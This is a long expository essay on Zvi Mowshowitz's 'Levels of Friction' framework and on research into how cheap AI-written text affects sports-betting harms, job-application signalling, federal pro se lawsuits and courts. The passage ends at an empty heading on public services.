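# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Levels of Friction": how cheap AI actions break social equilibria

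## Seven levels of friction and what separates them

*Levels of Friction* is an essay by the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about how hard things are to do in practice and what happens when they get easier. He published it on February 10, 2025, on Substack and on LessWrong, a discussion forum focused on rationality and artificial intelligence. LessWrong's moderators later "curated" the essay, which means they recommended it to all readers, with a note describing the concept as "an important building block" for designing incentives and societies. The essay sorts activities into seven levels, from those that happen automatically to those that are physically impossible. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that many institutions depend on friction and that AI is now removing a lot of it.

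The starting point is "Beware Trivial Inconveniences", a 2009 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked how China's internet censorship can work when almost anyone can get around it. Alexander had done so in a Chinese internet café, using a free proxy, a server that fetches blocked pages for the user. He argued that the government doesn't need to stop determined people, because a small nuisance keeps casual readers off foreign sites and most of those who do bother already distrusted the government. Mail-in rebates work for the same reason. A shop can offer $200 back on a television because many buyers will never send in the form.

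In *Friction*, a 2013 Stratechery article, the technology business writer Ben Thompson summed up the internet's effect as "the elimination of friction" and warned that whatever people had built on friction would go with it. One of his examples was surveillance. In the 1980s, Baltimore detectives who wanted a drug ring's call records had to work out which pay phones mattered and fit a recorder to each one. By 2013, most of the world's calls ran through a few large providers. Thompson argued that even if the legal principle had stayed the same, people would have lost the protection that the difficulty of this work had given them. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, later argued for regulation that puts some friction back into digital systems, and Mowshowitz contributes a seven-level scale of friction.

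### The scale

Friction here means anything that makes an action harder to take, including time, money, tedium, skill, legal risk and social disapproval. Mowshowitz ranks activities by friction from level 0 to level 6, and often calls a level a "category". Some of the examples below are his.

- Level 0: the thing happens by default, or someone requires it or pays heavily for it. A pension scheme that enrols all new employees unless they opt out is at level 0.
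- Level 1: legal, everywhere, advertised, with almost nothing in the way. Ordering a pizza by phone is at level 1.
- Level 2: available and mostly safe, but annoying. Anyone may file a lawsuit, and the expense and bother put most people off.
- Level 3: illegal or tricky, with some danger of real legal trouble or a serious loss of status. Buying cocaine would qualify in most countries.
- Level 4: illegal, and the authorities will try to stop you or ruin your life over it. Mowshowitz's examples are rape and murder.
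- Level 5: governments will move the world to stop you, as with terrorism or nuclear weapons.
- Level 6: physically impossible. Perpetual motion belongs here, and so, Mowshowitz adds, does reading all of his blog posts.

An activity's level depends on how easy it is in practice and what happens to someone who tries it, not on the wording of the law. Building a house is legal, but where permits are slow enough and conditions strict enough, Mowshowitz puts it at level 3 or even 4, alongside things the law forbids. He says the same of letting children play outside. He is not strict about these placements, and elsewhere he describes housing reform as getting construction from level 2 to level 1. Forbidden activities can also be easy in practice. Mowshowitz would like unenforced rules, and forms that people can complete only by lying, to still deter most people, but he thinks they no longer do.

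Most of the essay's argument depends on the lower end of the scale, where the law may not change between levels. A product can be equally legal at levels 1 and 2, but at level 2 people have to go looking for it.

### Where the ranking strains

The description of level 3 joins legal trouble and loss of status with an "or", which is a problem because effort, legal risk and disapproval are different things and often don't occur together. Driving slightly over the speed limit is illegal but takes no effort. Climbing Everest is legal and admired, but most people could not do it. Telling new parents that their baby is ugly is legal and easy, but few people do it because others would disapprove. Sports betting is a current example of something common that many people disapprove of. According to the Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet*, half of American men under 50 now have a betting account, while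 nearly half of Americans say that sports gambling is bad for society and for sports.

The single scale is defensible if it measures the total of all these frictions as the person deciding sees it. That total is probably good enough for estimating how many people will do something, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when one of the frictions disappears. Suppose paperwork keeps one activity at level 2 and embarrassment keeps another there. Software that fills in forms will change the first activity's level and leave the second's about the same. So predicting how AI will affect an activity requires knowing both its level and what keeps it there.

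The other difficulty is that the same friction affects people differently. *Rethinking friction*, a reply to Mowshowitz on LessWrong, describes five expensive sports cars parked illegally at a beach, all with tickets. A fine that deters most drivers was roughly the price of parking for these owners. Similarly, a lawsuit is far less trouble for a company with lawyers on staff than for a tenant. Scruples also matter, because someone who will not lie cannot get through a procedure that in practice demands a lie. Mowshowitz thinks the American medical system contains several such procedures.

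An activity's level therefore depends on the person and the place, and Mowshowitz's numbers are shorthand for what a typical person faces. The shorthand causes few problems when most people are in a similar position, but it can mislead when a small group does most of an activity or suffers most of the harm, as in his leading example.

### Sports betting in the United States

A 1992 federal law barred sports betting in nearly every state. Until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018, placing a legal bet usually meant a trip to Nevada, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens' Personal Financial Health Suffered*. *Florida's surge in gambling helpline calls isn't what it seems*, a column from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate that a third of Americans bet anyway, with about $150 billion a year going to offshore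 bookmakers. Much of that betting might belong at level 3 by the letter of the law, but Mowshowitz's level 2 looks fair given what happened to the people who tried it.

More than thirty states now allow betting by phone, according to *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Customers download an app, prove their age and location, and bet from home, often after seeing the app advertised during the game. Mowshowitz puts this at level 1 and says there is very strong evidence that moving it there was a mistake. He would still allow betting at physical venues and would leave alone people who get around the rules by disguising their location with a VPN. His claim therefore depends on evidence that betting by phone does more harm than betting in person.

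Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio made nearly that comparison in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, using credit reports for about 7 million Americans and the differences in when states legalized betting. Legal betting of any kind was associated with a drop of 0.7 points in the average credit score. When states that already had in-person betting added online betting, the average score dropped by about 12 more points, and bankruptcies, debts in collection and missed card and car payments rose. These averages cover whole populations, most of whom presumably never placed a bet.

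The direction of that result has stayed the same across drafts, but its size has changed. The UCLA Anderson Review reported that the 2024 version found a 25 to 30 percent rise in bankruptcy filings in states with online betting. Marquette Law School's *What the Research Shows about Mobile Sports Betting* (2025) describes a 2025 version in which the rise was roughly 10 percent and credit scores fell three times as far with online access as with physical sportsbooks alone. In the published abstract, that ratio is closer to seventeen to one. The estimates support the claim that online access makes financial outcomes worse, but they vary too much to show reliably how much worse.

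A newer study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), comes close to measuring friction itself. Betting apps check where the phone is, not where its owner lives, so someone in a state without legal betting can drive over the border and place a bet. The study compared counties in legal states with counties just outside them and with others at least 60 miles away. Legalization raised sportsbook spending about tenfold in legal states. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, spending rose roughly 14 percent as much, and the effect faded to about nothing by 60 miles. An hour's drive is enough to put nearly everyone off, which is Alexander's point about the proxy.

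Goss and Mangrum also looked at delinquency, meaning debts at least 90 days overdue. In legal counties, the share of people with such a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7 percent. Only 3.1 percent of the population had taken up betting, so if the new bettors account for the whole rise, their delinquency rate went up by about 10 points, roughly doubling. Goss and Mangrum call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It also warrants caution because they found that delinquency just across the border rose more than half as much as in legal counties, though betting rose only about a seventh as much. People who will drive to place a bet may be at greater risk than most, or something besides betting may be affecting delinquency.

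Calls for help show a similar difference between betting by phone and betting at a venue. Ozer, Greenwood and Gopal, in *Let it Ride!*, found that calls to the national gambling hotline rose when states legalized online betting but did not change significantly when they legalized physical sportsbooks. Costello College of Business' *Is legalized sports betting a safe bet?* (2026) puts the online rise at 22.8 percent and quotes Greenwood's warning that null results, like the one for physical venues, are hard to interpret. Hotline calls are also an unreliable measure. Betting adverts print the number, and the Reason Foundation notes that after Massachusetts legalized mobile betting, more than half of some 2,000 calls came from people without a gambling problem who wanted help with their apps. Ozer and his colleagues also report more suicides after online legalization, whereas Taylor and colleagues,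 in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (2025), find no increase.

Some economists distrust much of this literature. In *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations*, Walker and Evans argue that three working papers from 2024 that dominated the public debate have serious methodological problems. Even a solid estimate of harm would not by itself make legalization a mistake, because most bettors presumably enjoy betting. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026) uses an experiment with 444 high-volume bettors to weigh the entertainment they get against their overoptimism and trouble with self-control.

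Together, the studies support Mowshowitz's distinction between levels of friction. Betting by phone appears to do more financial damage than betting at a counter, even though both are legal, and a scale with only "legal" and "illegal" would miss that difference. But his claim of "very strong evidence" of a mistake goes further than the data. The comparisons also don't separate the ease of the app from the advertising that arrived with it, and Mowshowitz blames both.

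### Principles for choosing a level

Betting is an exception for Mowshowitz, who usually wants less friction. He thinks most friction is wasteful, because paperwork and phone calls take time, fill people with dread, and leave useful things undone. Much of the essay therefore argues for deregulation. Housing, green energy, transmission lines and drug development should all be at level 1, he argues, and having children should be at level 1 or, better still, 0. Formal permission is not enough, since few developers will build if they need years of hearings first. He thinks subsidies are mostly unnecessary, because he expects the large gains to come from removing the obstacles between levels 2 and 1.

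People choose among options, so their choices often depend on relative friction, meaning how hard one option is compared with its alternatives. A city that piles requirements on licensed street vendors and ignores unlicensed ones makes breaking the rules easier than following them, even without loosening any rule. Mowshowitz warns against this pattern in particular, in which the orderly way of doing something becomes less convenient than the disorderly way. The best argument against his own policy on betting follows from the same reasoning. The Reason Foundation predicts that tighter rules on legal apps would send customers back to offshore sites, which do not check anyone's age. Whether that happens depends on how hard the offshore sites are to use, and a bettor who would not drive an hour to place a bet might well type in a different web address.

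Mowshowitz thinks harmful activities should be harder to do than the useful ones they compete with, and should be at level 2 or above. Where possible, he prefers to add this friction with a tax rather than wasted time. He is much more reluctant to push private, consensual activities up to level 3 or 4, because he thinks prohibiting vices reliably backfires. That leaves a fairly narrow range for gambling, alcohol and cigarettes, in which they are legal and available but slightly inconvenient.

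The last principle is that changing an activity's level of friction can change its nature as well as its volume. The Costello College of Business article describes betting apps that offer wagers on a coin toss or one player's fouls and deliver small wins at irregular intervals, a pattern Greenwood considers addictive by design. Few people would have flown to Las Vegas to bet on a coin toss. When placing a bet on a phone takes seconds, a company can sell hundreds of tiny bets during a single game, and betting changes from an occasional outing into something closer to a habit.

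## The argument that removing friction breaks institutions

Mowshowitz calls friction "load-bearing" when an institution depends on it. For example, a shop can afford a generous returns policy because most customers won't make the trip to return something without a reason, whether or not anyone at the shop has realized this.

Mowshowitz gives five causes. Friction makes harmful acts such as theft, fraud and excessive noise rarer. Some offers, like that returns policy or an email address anyone can write to, are harmless until somebody exploits them ruthlessly at scale. Some acts, such as sending a handwritten thank-you note, convey information because they take effort. Others use up people's time or another scarce resource, and the effort they require limits demand where charging money would be awkward, as with job applications. The last cause is relative friction. Making only one option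 easier favours it over the alternatives, even if nobody intended this.

Retailers depend on several kinds of friction. A discount that takes effort to find goes to customers who care about the price, while everyone else pays in full. A free sample gets a little of a potential customer's attention. Asking for a refund is annoying enough that the shop can mostly assume the request is genuine. An AI agent that found every discount, ordered every sample and requested every refund would collect the benefits without giving the retailer a customer's attention or evidence of a real complaint.

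### Effort as signal, price and practice

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when effort works as a signal. Employers can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but they can see how much education applicants have. They can use education to tell applicants apart only if less productive applicants must spend more money or time, or endure more strain, to get it. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would choose the same amount of education.

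In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't aim for the threshold if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then identify the more productive workers perfectly by their education, even though it teaches them nothing in this example.

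Now suppose a new tool cuts the effort of producing the signal to a tenth for everyone. Everyone then meets the old threshold, so the signal is worthless. The employer can restore it by raising the threshold to between 10 and 20, but only if the signal can go that high, and there is a limit to how well a cover letter can be tailored to a job. If the tool also makes the effort equal for the groups, no threshold will separate them. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work, tailored applications became far less informative after language models arrived.

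Losing a signal can leave people better off. If Spence's two groups are the same size, employers who can't tell them apart pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, less productive workers get 1, and more productive workers get 2 minus an education cost of more than 0.5, so both groups end up with less than 1.5. This calculation leaves out any benefit from matching people to jobs that suit them.

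Effort can also deter people who would gain little from applying. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied welfare programmes and used "ordeal" to mean a burden that people must bear to qualify and that produces nothing of value itself. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units deters the second person and leaves the first with a net gain of 89. The ordeal is equally burdensome for both, so it sorts them by how much they stand to gain, whereas education in Spence's model sorts people by how burdensome it is for them to acquire. If software cuts the ordeal to 1 unit, both apply.

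Nichols and Zeckhauser add that ordeals sort applicants better when they are least burdensome for the people who need the benefit most. A rule that pays medical bills only for hospital patients is a small burden for someone who would want to be in hospital anyway. *Ethics of Economic Ordeals* notes that many activists and scholars oppose one kind of ordeal, make-work for welfare recipients, and some argue that it humiliates people who are already entitled to the money.

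Effort is often the point of schoolwork. A student learns by writing the essay, and the teacher has no other use for it. Mowshowitz expects schools and universities to break first for this reason, and thinks that might be very good for education if they adapt. In a later newsletter issue, *AI 168 Not Leading the Future*, he writes that easy access to the destination "destroys the journey and its useful frictions". Practice is also the hardest of these functions to replace. An employer can look for another signal, and an agency can ration by money or lottery, but charging students a fee for essays would not teach them to write.

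### The argument in five steps

Mowshowitz does not set his argument out formally, but it needs roughly these premises and this conclusion:

1. Some institutions rely on effort to limit or sort the people who use them.
2. AI moves many of the actions involved from level 2, legal but annoying, to level 1 or 0.
3. People respond to the change, though often late.
4. The receiving side does not gain enough from AI to compensate.
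5. So the institution must change or fail.

Lawsuits are one of Mowshowitz's main examples. He thinks the legal system is effectively designed around the expense and bother of suing. If AI did all the filings, many more cases would be worth bringing, and threats to sue would become credible. Legal rules that go unenforced today would start to matter, including some that make little sense in practice. He thinks the courts could plausibly break under the strain.

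In an invented example, an office pays 200 for each successful claim and can hear 200 claims a year. There are 100 people with strong claims, which succeed 90 percent of the time, and 900 with weak claims, which succeed 10 percent of the time. On average, a strong claim is therefore worth 180 to the person who files it, and a weak one is worth 20. When filing takes effort worth 50, only the people with strong claims file, and 90 succeed. When AI cuts that effort to 5, all 1,000 file, and 180 would succeed if the office could hear them all. The total effort spent on filing is 5,000 in both cases.

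But the office can hear only 200. If it picks them at random, it hears about 20 strong claims and 180 weak ones, and 36 succeed instead of 90. The old friction prevented this, but it also kept out 90 claims that would have succeeded, as many as the number that did succeed.

### Does effort sort people well?

Courts and agencies clearly rely on effort to limit the number of cases they receive, but it is much less clear that effort screens out the right people. Paperwork is especially hard for people who are ill, busy or bad at forms, none of which makes their claims weak. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, quoted in Arbel (2025), gives cost and availability as the main reason so few individuals and small businesses use legal services. If she is right, friction keeps out many good cases along with the bad ones. Removing it could still break a court, but there would be less reason to restore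 the same friction.

### Will AI make these actions easy?

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that better AI will not by default get clients the legal results they want for less money. They see three obstacles. Rules against practising law without a licence may stop companies and charities from offering AI legal help. Litigation is a contest, so if both sides can produce more, each may have to produce more to get the same result. And judges need time to decide cases. AI could therefore make outputs, such as motions and briefs, very cheap while outcomes, such as a favourable settlement, stay expensive.

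Curl and colleagues' historical precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the two sides exchange documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers used the growing number of digital files to drive up each other's costs, by requesting too much or by burying the useful pages in irrelevant ones. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page that appeared at trial. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to establish how digitization affected costs.

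Most of this doesn't undermine Mowshowitz's premise, which requires only that lawsuits become cheap to file, not cheap to win. Curl and colleagues themselves expect AI to cut the cost of filing and bring more disputes to court, and an arms race within each case would add to the courts' workload.

Their objection is stronger on timing. In *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)*, a 2026 podcast by Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, Narayanan compares AI with electricity, which factories took about 40 years to use well because they had to reorganise their buildings and workforces around it. Law firms may be just as slow. But a tenant with a chatbot has nothing to reorganise, so filings could rise well before the profession changes.

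Mowshowitz has since accepted that some of the effort remains. An employment lawyer reported that workplace complaints, once about as long as an email, are now about 30 pages. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz had no doubt that AI was responsible, but pointed out that the employee still has to gather and document the facts. Filing a complaint therefore seems closer to level 1 than level 0.

### Will people respond?

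People often fail to do things that are easy and plainly in their interest. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70 percent of Americans sued over debts lose by default because they never respond, even though responding is not complicated and many of the suits have no merit. New York has a form on which defendants mostly tick boxes. Even this form has some friction, since one box asks whether they wish to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay.

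As technology let collectors buy up debts and sue cheaply, debt lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. The difference in how collectors and defendants responded to lower costs suggests that the first people to take advantage of cheap filing will be those who file often and have money at stake, not necessarily those whom the old friction treated unfairly.

The two decades of growth also fit Mowshowitz's view that people can be very slow to notice that incentives have changed, but that behaviour then shifts quickly and the new norms are hard to reverse. He may well be right, but this makes his prediction hard to test, because a court that has seen no flood of cases may be safe or may just not have seen it yet.

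### Can the receiving side keep up?

The receiving side can use AI too. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications and writes objections for neighbours, along with speeches and videos aimed at local councillors. The government plans to use AI to speed up planning, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025), and AI could presumably read the objections too.

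Mowshowitz anticipated this reply in one sentence of the original essay. He wrote that AI will help defendants as well, but that "for many reasons this is a highly incomplete solution," without listing the reasons.

He has since moved somewhat towards the objection. In *AI #156 Part 2*, he writes that if one person's AI expands a paragraph into 30 pages, the recipient's AI can condense them back into a paragraph and answer questions about the rest, which "could be net good". In *AI 168 Not Leading the Future*, he says that AI is making every channel more vulnerable to spam but that things are mostly under control for now. He still expects trouble wherever an action burdens everyone except the person taking it.

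Other writers give better reasons for doubting the defence. In *Adversarial Communication*, the programmer Glyph (2026) argues that language models produce nonsense faster than anyone can answer it thoughtfully, and that spam and fraud shift the burden onto the recipient. Curl and colleagues point to the limited capacity of judges, citing a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel also calculated that moving all American spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent. Judges can use AI themselves, and one early report suggests that it is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster. But Curl and colleagues want humans to keep deciding cases, a preference they call a value judgement, and this limits how much the courts can speed up.

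Summaries don't help when particular words oblige an institution to act. Mowshowitz quotes the finance writer Patrick McKenzie, who gives the example of Regulation E, an American rule on errors in electronic payments. McKenzie estimates that a customer who mentions it in a complaint costs the bank about $200. The total has stayed down because few customers know to mention the rule, but a chatbot can tell all of them. Mowshowitz agrees that such "magic words" are the bigger problem, though he expects banks to use AI to handle the complaints more cheaply and to spot invalid ones.

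In the invented office, the result depends on whether its software can tell strong claims from weak ones. If it tells them apart perfectly, the office hears all 100 strong claims and 100 of the weak ones, and 100 succeed, better than the 90 under the old friction. If the claimants' software makes weak claims look just like strong ones, the office again picks at random, and 36 succeed.

### Must the institution change or fail?

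An overloaded institution can also keep operating but do its job worse. Curl and colleagues describe state courts that handled a surge in debt cases by giving them to court assistants or by running "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence.

Overload also creates its own friction through queues. Zeckhauser, in *Strategic Sorting*, calls waiting time the most common ordeal in health care. Even without a queue, some people would not file with the office in the example, because a claim is worth less when it may never be heard. Once the chance of a hearing falls to a quarter, a weak claim is worth 5, the same as it costs to file. The number of claims would therefore settle at a stable equilibrium of around 800, of which about 40 would succeed, which is much worse than the old equilibrium.

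"Change or fail" is therefore too strong, unless failing includes getting steadily worse. Mowshowitz makes the milder claim that breaking an equilibrium need not be bad but will probably require adjustments. A commenter on his essay gave the example of recorded music. Napster and its successors made copying songs much easier around 2000, and listeners can now get almost any song free on YouTube or through a cheap subscription.

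McKenzie points out that the US Constitution does not let officials dismiss a valid due process claim because a machine wrote it. Mowshowitz expects the Supreme Court to find a way to adjust even constitutional rights. If everyone starts demanding every procedure they are entitled to, he thinks the courts will let AI handle much of the process or change how much of it people are guaranteed.

### Good and bad breakage

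Mowshowitz does not want to save every arrangement that depends on friction. In *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class*, the programmer geohot (2026) argues that companies can cheaply waste their customers' time with procedures that drive people just to the point of frustration, and he welcomes AI removing that advantage. Hoffman is more pessimistic in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*. He expects firms and consumers to use bots to fight over contract terms like "timely" and "reasonable", which would waste both sides' money and shift power slightly towards the firms.

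In *AI 168 Not Leading the Future*, Mowshowitz predicts that AI will be very good at finding legal ways to avoid tax, including some that an accountant with a reputation to protect would not suggest. Governments might respond by simplifying the tax code, which he would welcome. Otherwise, he fears the rich will mostly stop paying much tax.

These cases all involve actions that were already legal or nearly so. Mowshowitz adds that more capable AI may also make actions at levels 3, 4 and 5 easy, or start taking them on its own. Some of this would be good, where the friction came from physical limits or outdated worries, but some would be a crisis. He thinks the development of frontier models that might kill everyone should already be at level 2, with governments ready to move it to level 3 or 4 at short notice.

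## What cheap AI writing has done to hiring, courts and public services

When Mowshowitz published his essay in February 2025, he thought AI-assisted applications had already made public job portals useless for software jobs. Researchers have since found that, as AI has made writing easier, employers learn less from applications, and courts and public agencies have more to read. So far, they have found few signs of institutions becoming unable to do their jobs.

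### Job applications

The clearest evidence of lost information comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the job post. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a sign of effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

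After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and these proposals no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. When workers used the platform's own AI tool, their more tailored proposals tended to have taken less effort.

To estimate how this could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without informative proposals, leaving employers with only bids and profiles. Employers then hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Better workers tend to have higher costs, so when they can't show their ability, they lose jobs to cheaper rivals. Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, falls by only 1 percent, because wages drop by 5 percent, which roughly makes up for the weaker hires, and workers no longer spend time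 on proposals. These results are simulated rather than observed, using a model fitted to data from before language models, and they exclude other effects of AI, such as making workers more productive.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies what happened after April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave workers on some paid plans a button that writes a tailored cover letter. Over the next five months, workers used it for about 17 percent of all cover letters, and they sent more than three quarters of those within a minute of clicking. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 36 percent even for letters written without the button, so people who still wrote their own letters probably benefited less from the effort, though some of them may have been using ChatGPT.

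Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which became 22 percent more strongly linked to getting a reply. Cui and colleagues found no evidence of a change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The simulation predicts that employers would fill only 1.5 percent fewer jobs, a drop that would be easy to miss. Most of the harm it predicts comes from changes in who gets hired, which overall hiring rates don't show. The studies do differ on wages, perhaps because cover letters had lost only part of their value. Reputation may not be a good replacement for the letters, since newcomers have none, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see in a worker's profile, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

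Neither study is a good test of whether AI floods employers with applications, because Freelancer.com limits how many a worker can send. Free members get 6 bids a month, and the $8.95 plan allows 100. Cui and colleagues think these caps may explain why they saw no surge. Ordinary job sites usually have no such limit, and Cui and colleagues note that LinkedIn reported a 45 percent rise in applications in 2025. An open portal for software jobs has neither the caps nor the reviews from past clients, so Mowshowitz may be right about it. But Freelancer.com, the market that researchers have measured most closely, kept working after it lost a useful signal.

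### Who gets the bigger boost

AI does not have to make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show why with a model in which an applicant sends an employer a pitch of quality s:

s = a + e_n + G·e_g + ε

- a is the effort the applicant puts into the pitch.
- e_n is the applicant's expertise, which is what the employer wants to know.
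- G is 1 if applicants can use AI and 0 if they can't.
- e_g is how much AI improves this particular applicant's pitch.
- ε is random noise.

The employer sees only s and knows whether AI is available. In the model's equilibrium, everyone puts in the same effort, so the employer can allow for it. But AI helps some applicants more than others, and the employer can't tell which. If it improved every pitch equally, the employer could allow for that too and would lose nothing. The effect of AI therefore depends on the covariance between e_n and e_g, which is positive if experts get the bigger boost and negative if novices do.

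Suppose that expertise, noise and the AI boost each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the employer's average squared error in judging expertise is 0.5. If the AI boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.67. If novices gain more, with a covariance of −0.5 between boost and expertise, it rises to 0.88. If experts gain more, with a covariance of 0.5, the error is 0.44, which is lower than without AI. The break-even covariance is about 0.37, so in this example AI helps the employer only if experts gain clearly more than novices. In principle a very negative covariance could also help, because the worst pitches would then come from the experts, but Cowgill and colleagues consider this unlikely.

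They tested the model in 2023 with 343 people writing pitches and 801 people judging them. Half the experiment was about hiring and half about investing in start-ups. Each writer produced pitches in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The judges, who had experience in the field, knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. The judges' screening errors rose by 4 to 9 percent when writers used ChatGPT, although the rise was not statistically significant when measured as the plain squared error. On average, the judges gave writers a 45 percent chance of being an expert both with and without ChatGPT, but with it they were worse at telling which writers were experts.

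Overall, the estimated covariance was slightly negative, at −0.012. For writers from non-English-speaking countries it was positive, at 0.056, which suggests that ChatGPT made the judges more accurate about this group. This may be because experts with imperfect English still know their field's English terms, so they can guide ChatGPT and spot its mistakes. The improvement is less certain than the overall loss, because a second measure, how unsure the judges were, did not differ significantly between the groups. The writers were paid volunteers using the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Newer models need less guidance, which could shrink the experts' advantage.

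### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts have received many more lawsuits from people without lawyers since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed there from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Pro se plaintiffs (those without a lawyer) filed 11.33 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent afterwards. Their average quarterly filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423. Total filings rose by only 2.9 percent, because pro se cases are a small part of the total and filings by lawyers fell slightly.

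The 2.9 percent figure understates the recent load because it is an average over nearly three years in which pro se filings kept accelerating. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026), who also exclude some mass litigation, put total filings in fiscal year 2025 at 14.4 percent above the pre-AI average. Pro se cases made up 59 percent of the increase.

Each case also involves more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response and order, in the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average pro se case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9. Because there were also more pro se cases, their total number of entries per court had risen by 158 percent. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5, which fits the arms race that Curl and colleagues predicted.

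Even so, pro se cases take about as long to resolve as they did before the pandemic, and Shah and Levy conclude that the courts are "not yet visibly buckling". Outcomes have also changed little. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after it, while the share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent. If the difficulty of filing had mainly kept out weak claims, the new cases should be doing much worse than the old ones. So far they are not, though cases that take longer than 180 days may turn out differently.

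Cohen-Sasson's results for individual complaints look less encouraging. He scored complaints on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, words that language models overuse, and varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he measured the increase over that baseline, which came to 13.9 percent of complaints written without a court template. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law than others from the same period, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. Citations may once have shown that somebody had worked on a case, but they now seem a poor guide to its strength.

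The higher dismissal rate is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes stayed stable. If about one in six complaints is flagged, and flagged complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall rate rises by little more than one point. The gap also doesn't show that AI harms a case. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70 percent of the others, and beginners may bring weaker cases or handle them worse whatever software they use.

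### Whether AI caused the rise

Cohen-Sasson describes his design as associational. ChatGPT became available to everyone at the same time, so he had no courts or litigants without it to use as a comparison. He adjusted for the district, the type of case and the pandemic, but something else could have changed after 2022. His AI flag also detects a style of writing, so it can't show that a particular plaintiff used AI.

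Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other possible causes for the rise in filings. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, as households fell deeper into debt. In 2025, the federal government cut back the agencies that used to bring cases for people who couldn't afford a lawyer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. The response also notes that pro se filings rose by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, before AI could have been the cause.

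These explanations probably account for part of the rise, but neither fits all the data. People who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, so hardship should produce more defendants without lawyers. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with a pro se defendant fell slightly, while the number with a pro se plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167. The retreat of federal agencies could explain more plaintiffs, but it came too late to explain the rise in the pro se share from 11.4 to 14.5 percent by fiscal year 2024.

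AI fits the pattern better. The rise is concentrated in cases such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a clear story, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors often make mistakes and that the benchmark behind this one did not include legal text. The criticism of the benchmark is fair, but the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increase. AI is probably responsible for much of the growth in pro se filings, though this evidence does not measure its share.

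### Requests to public services

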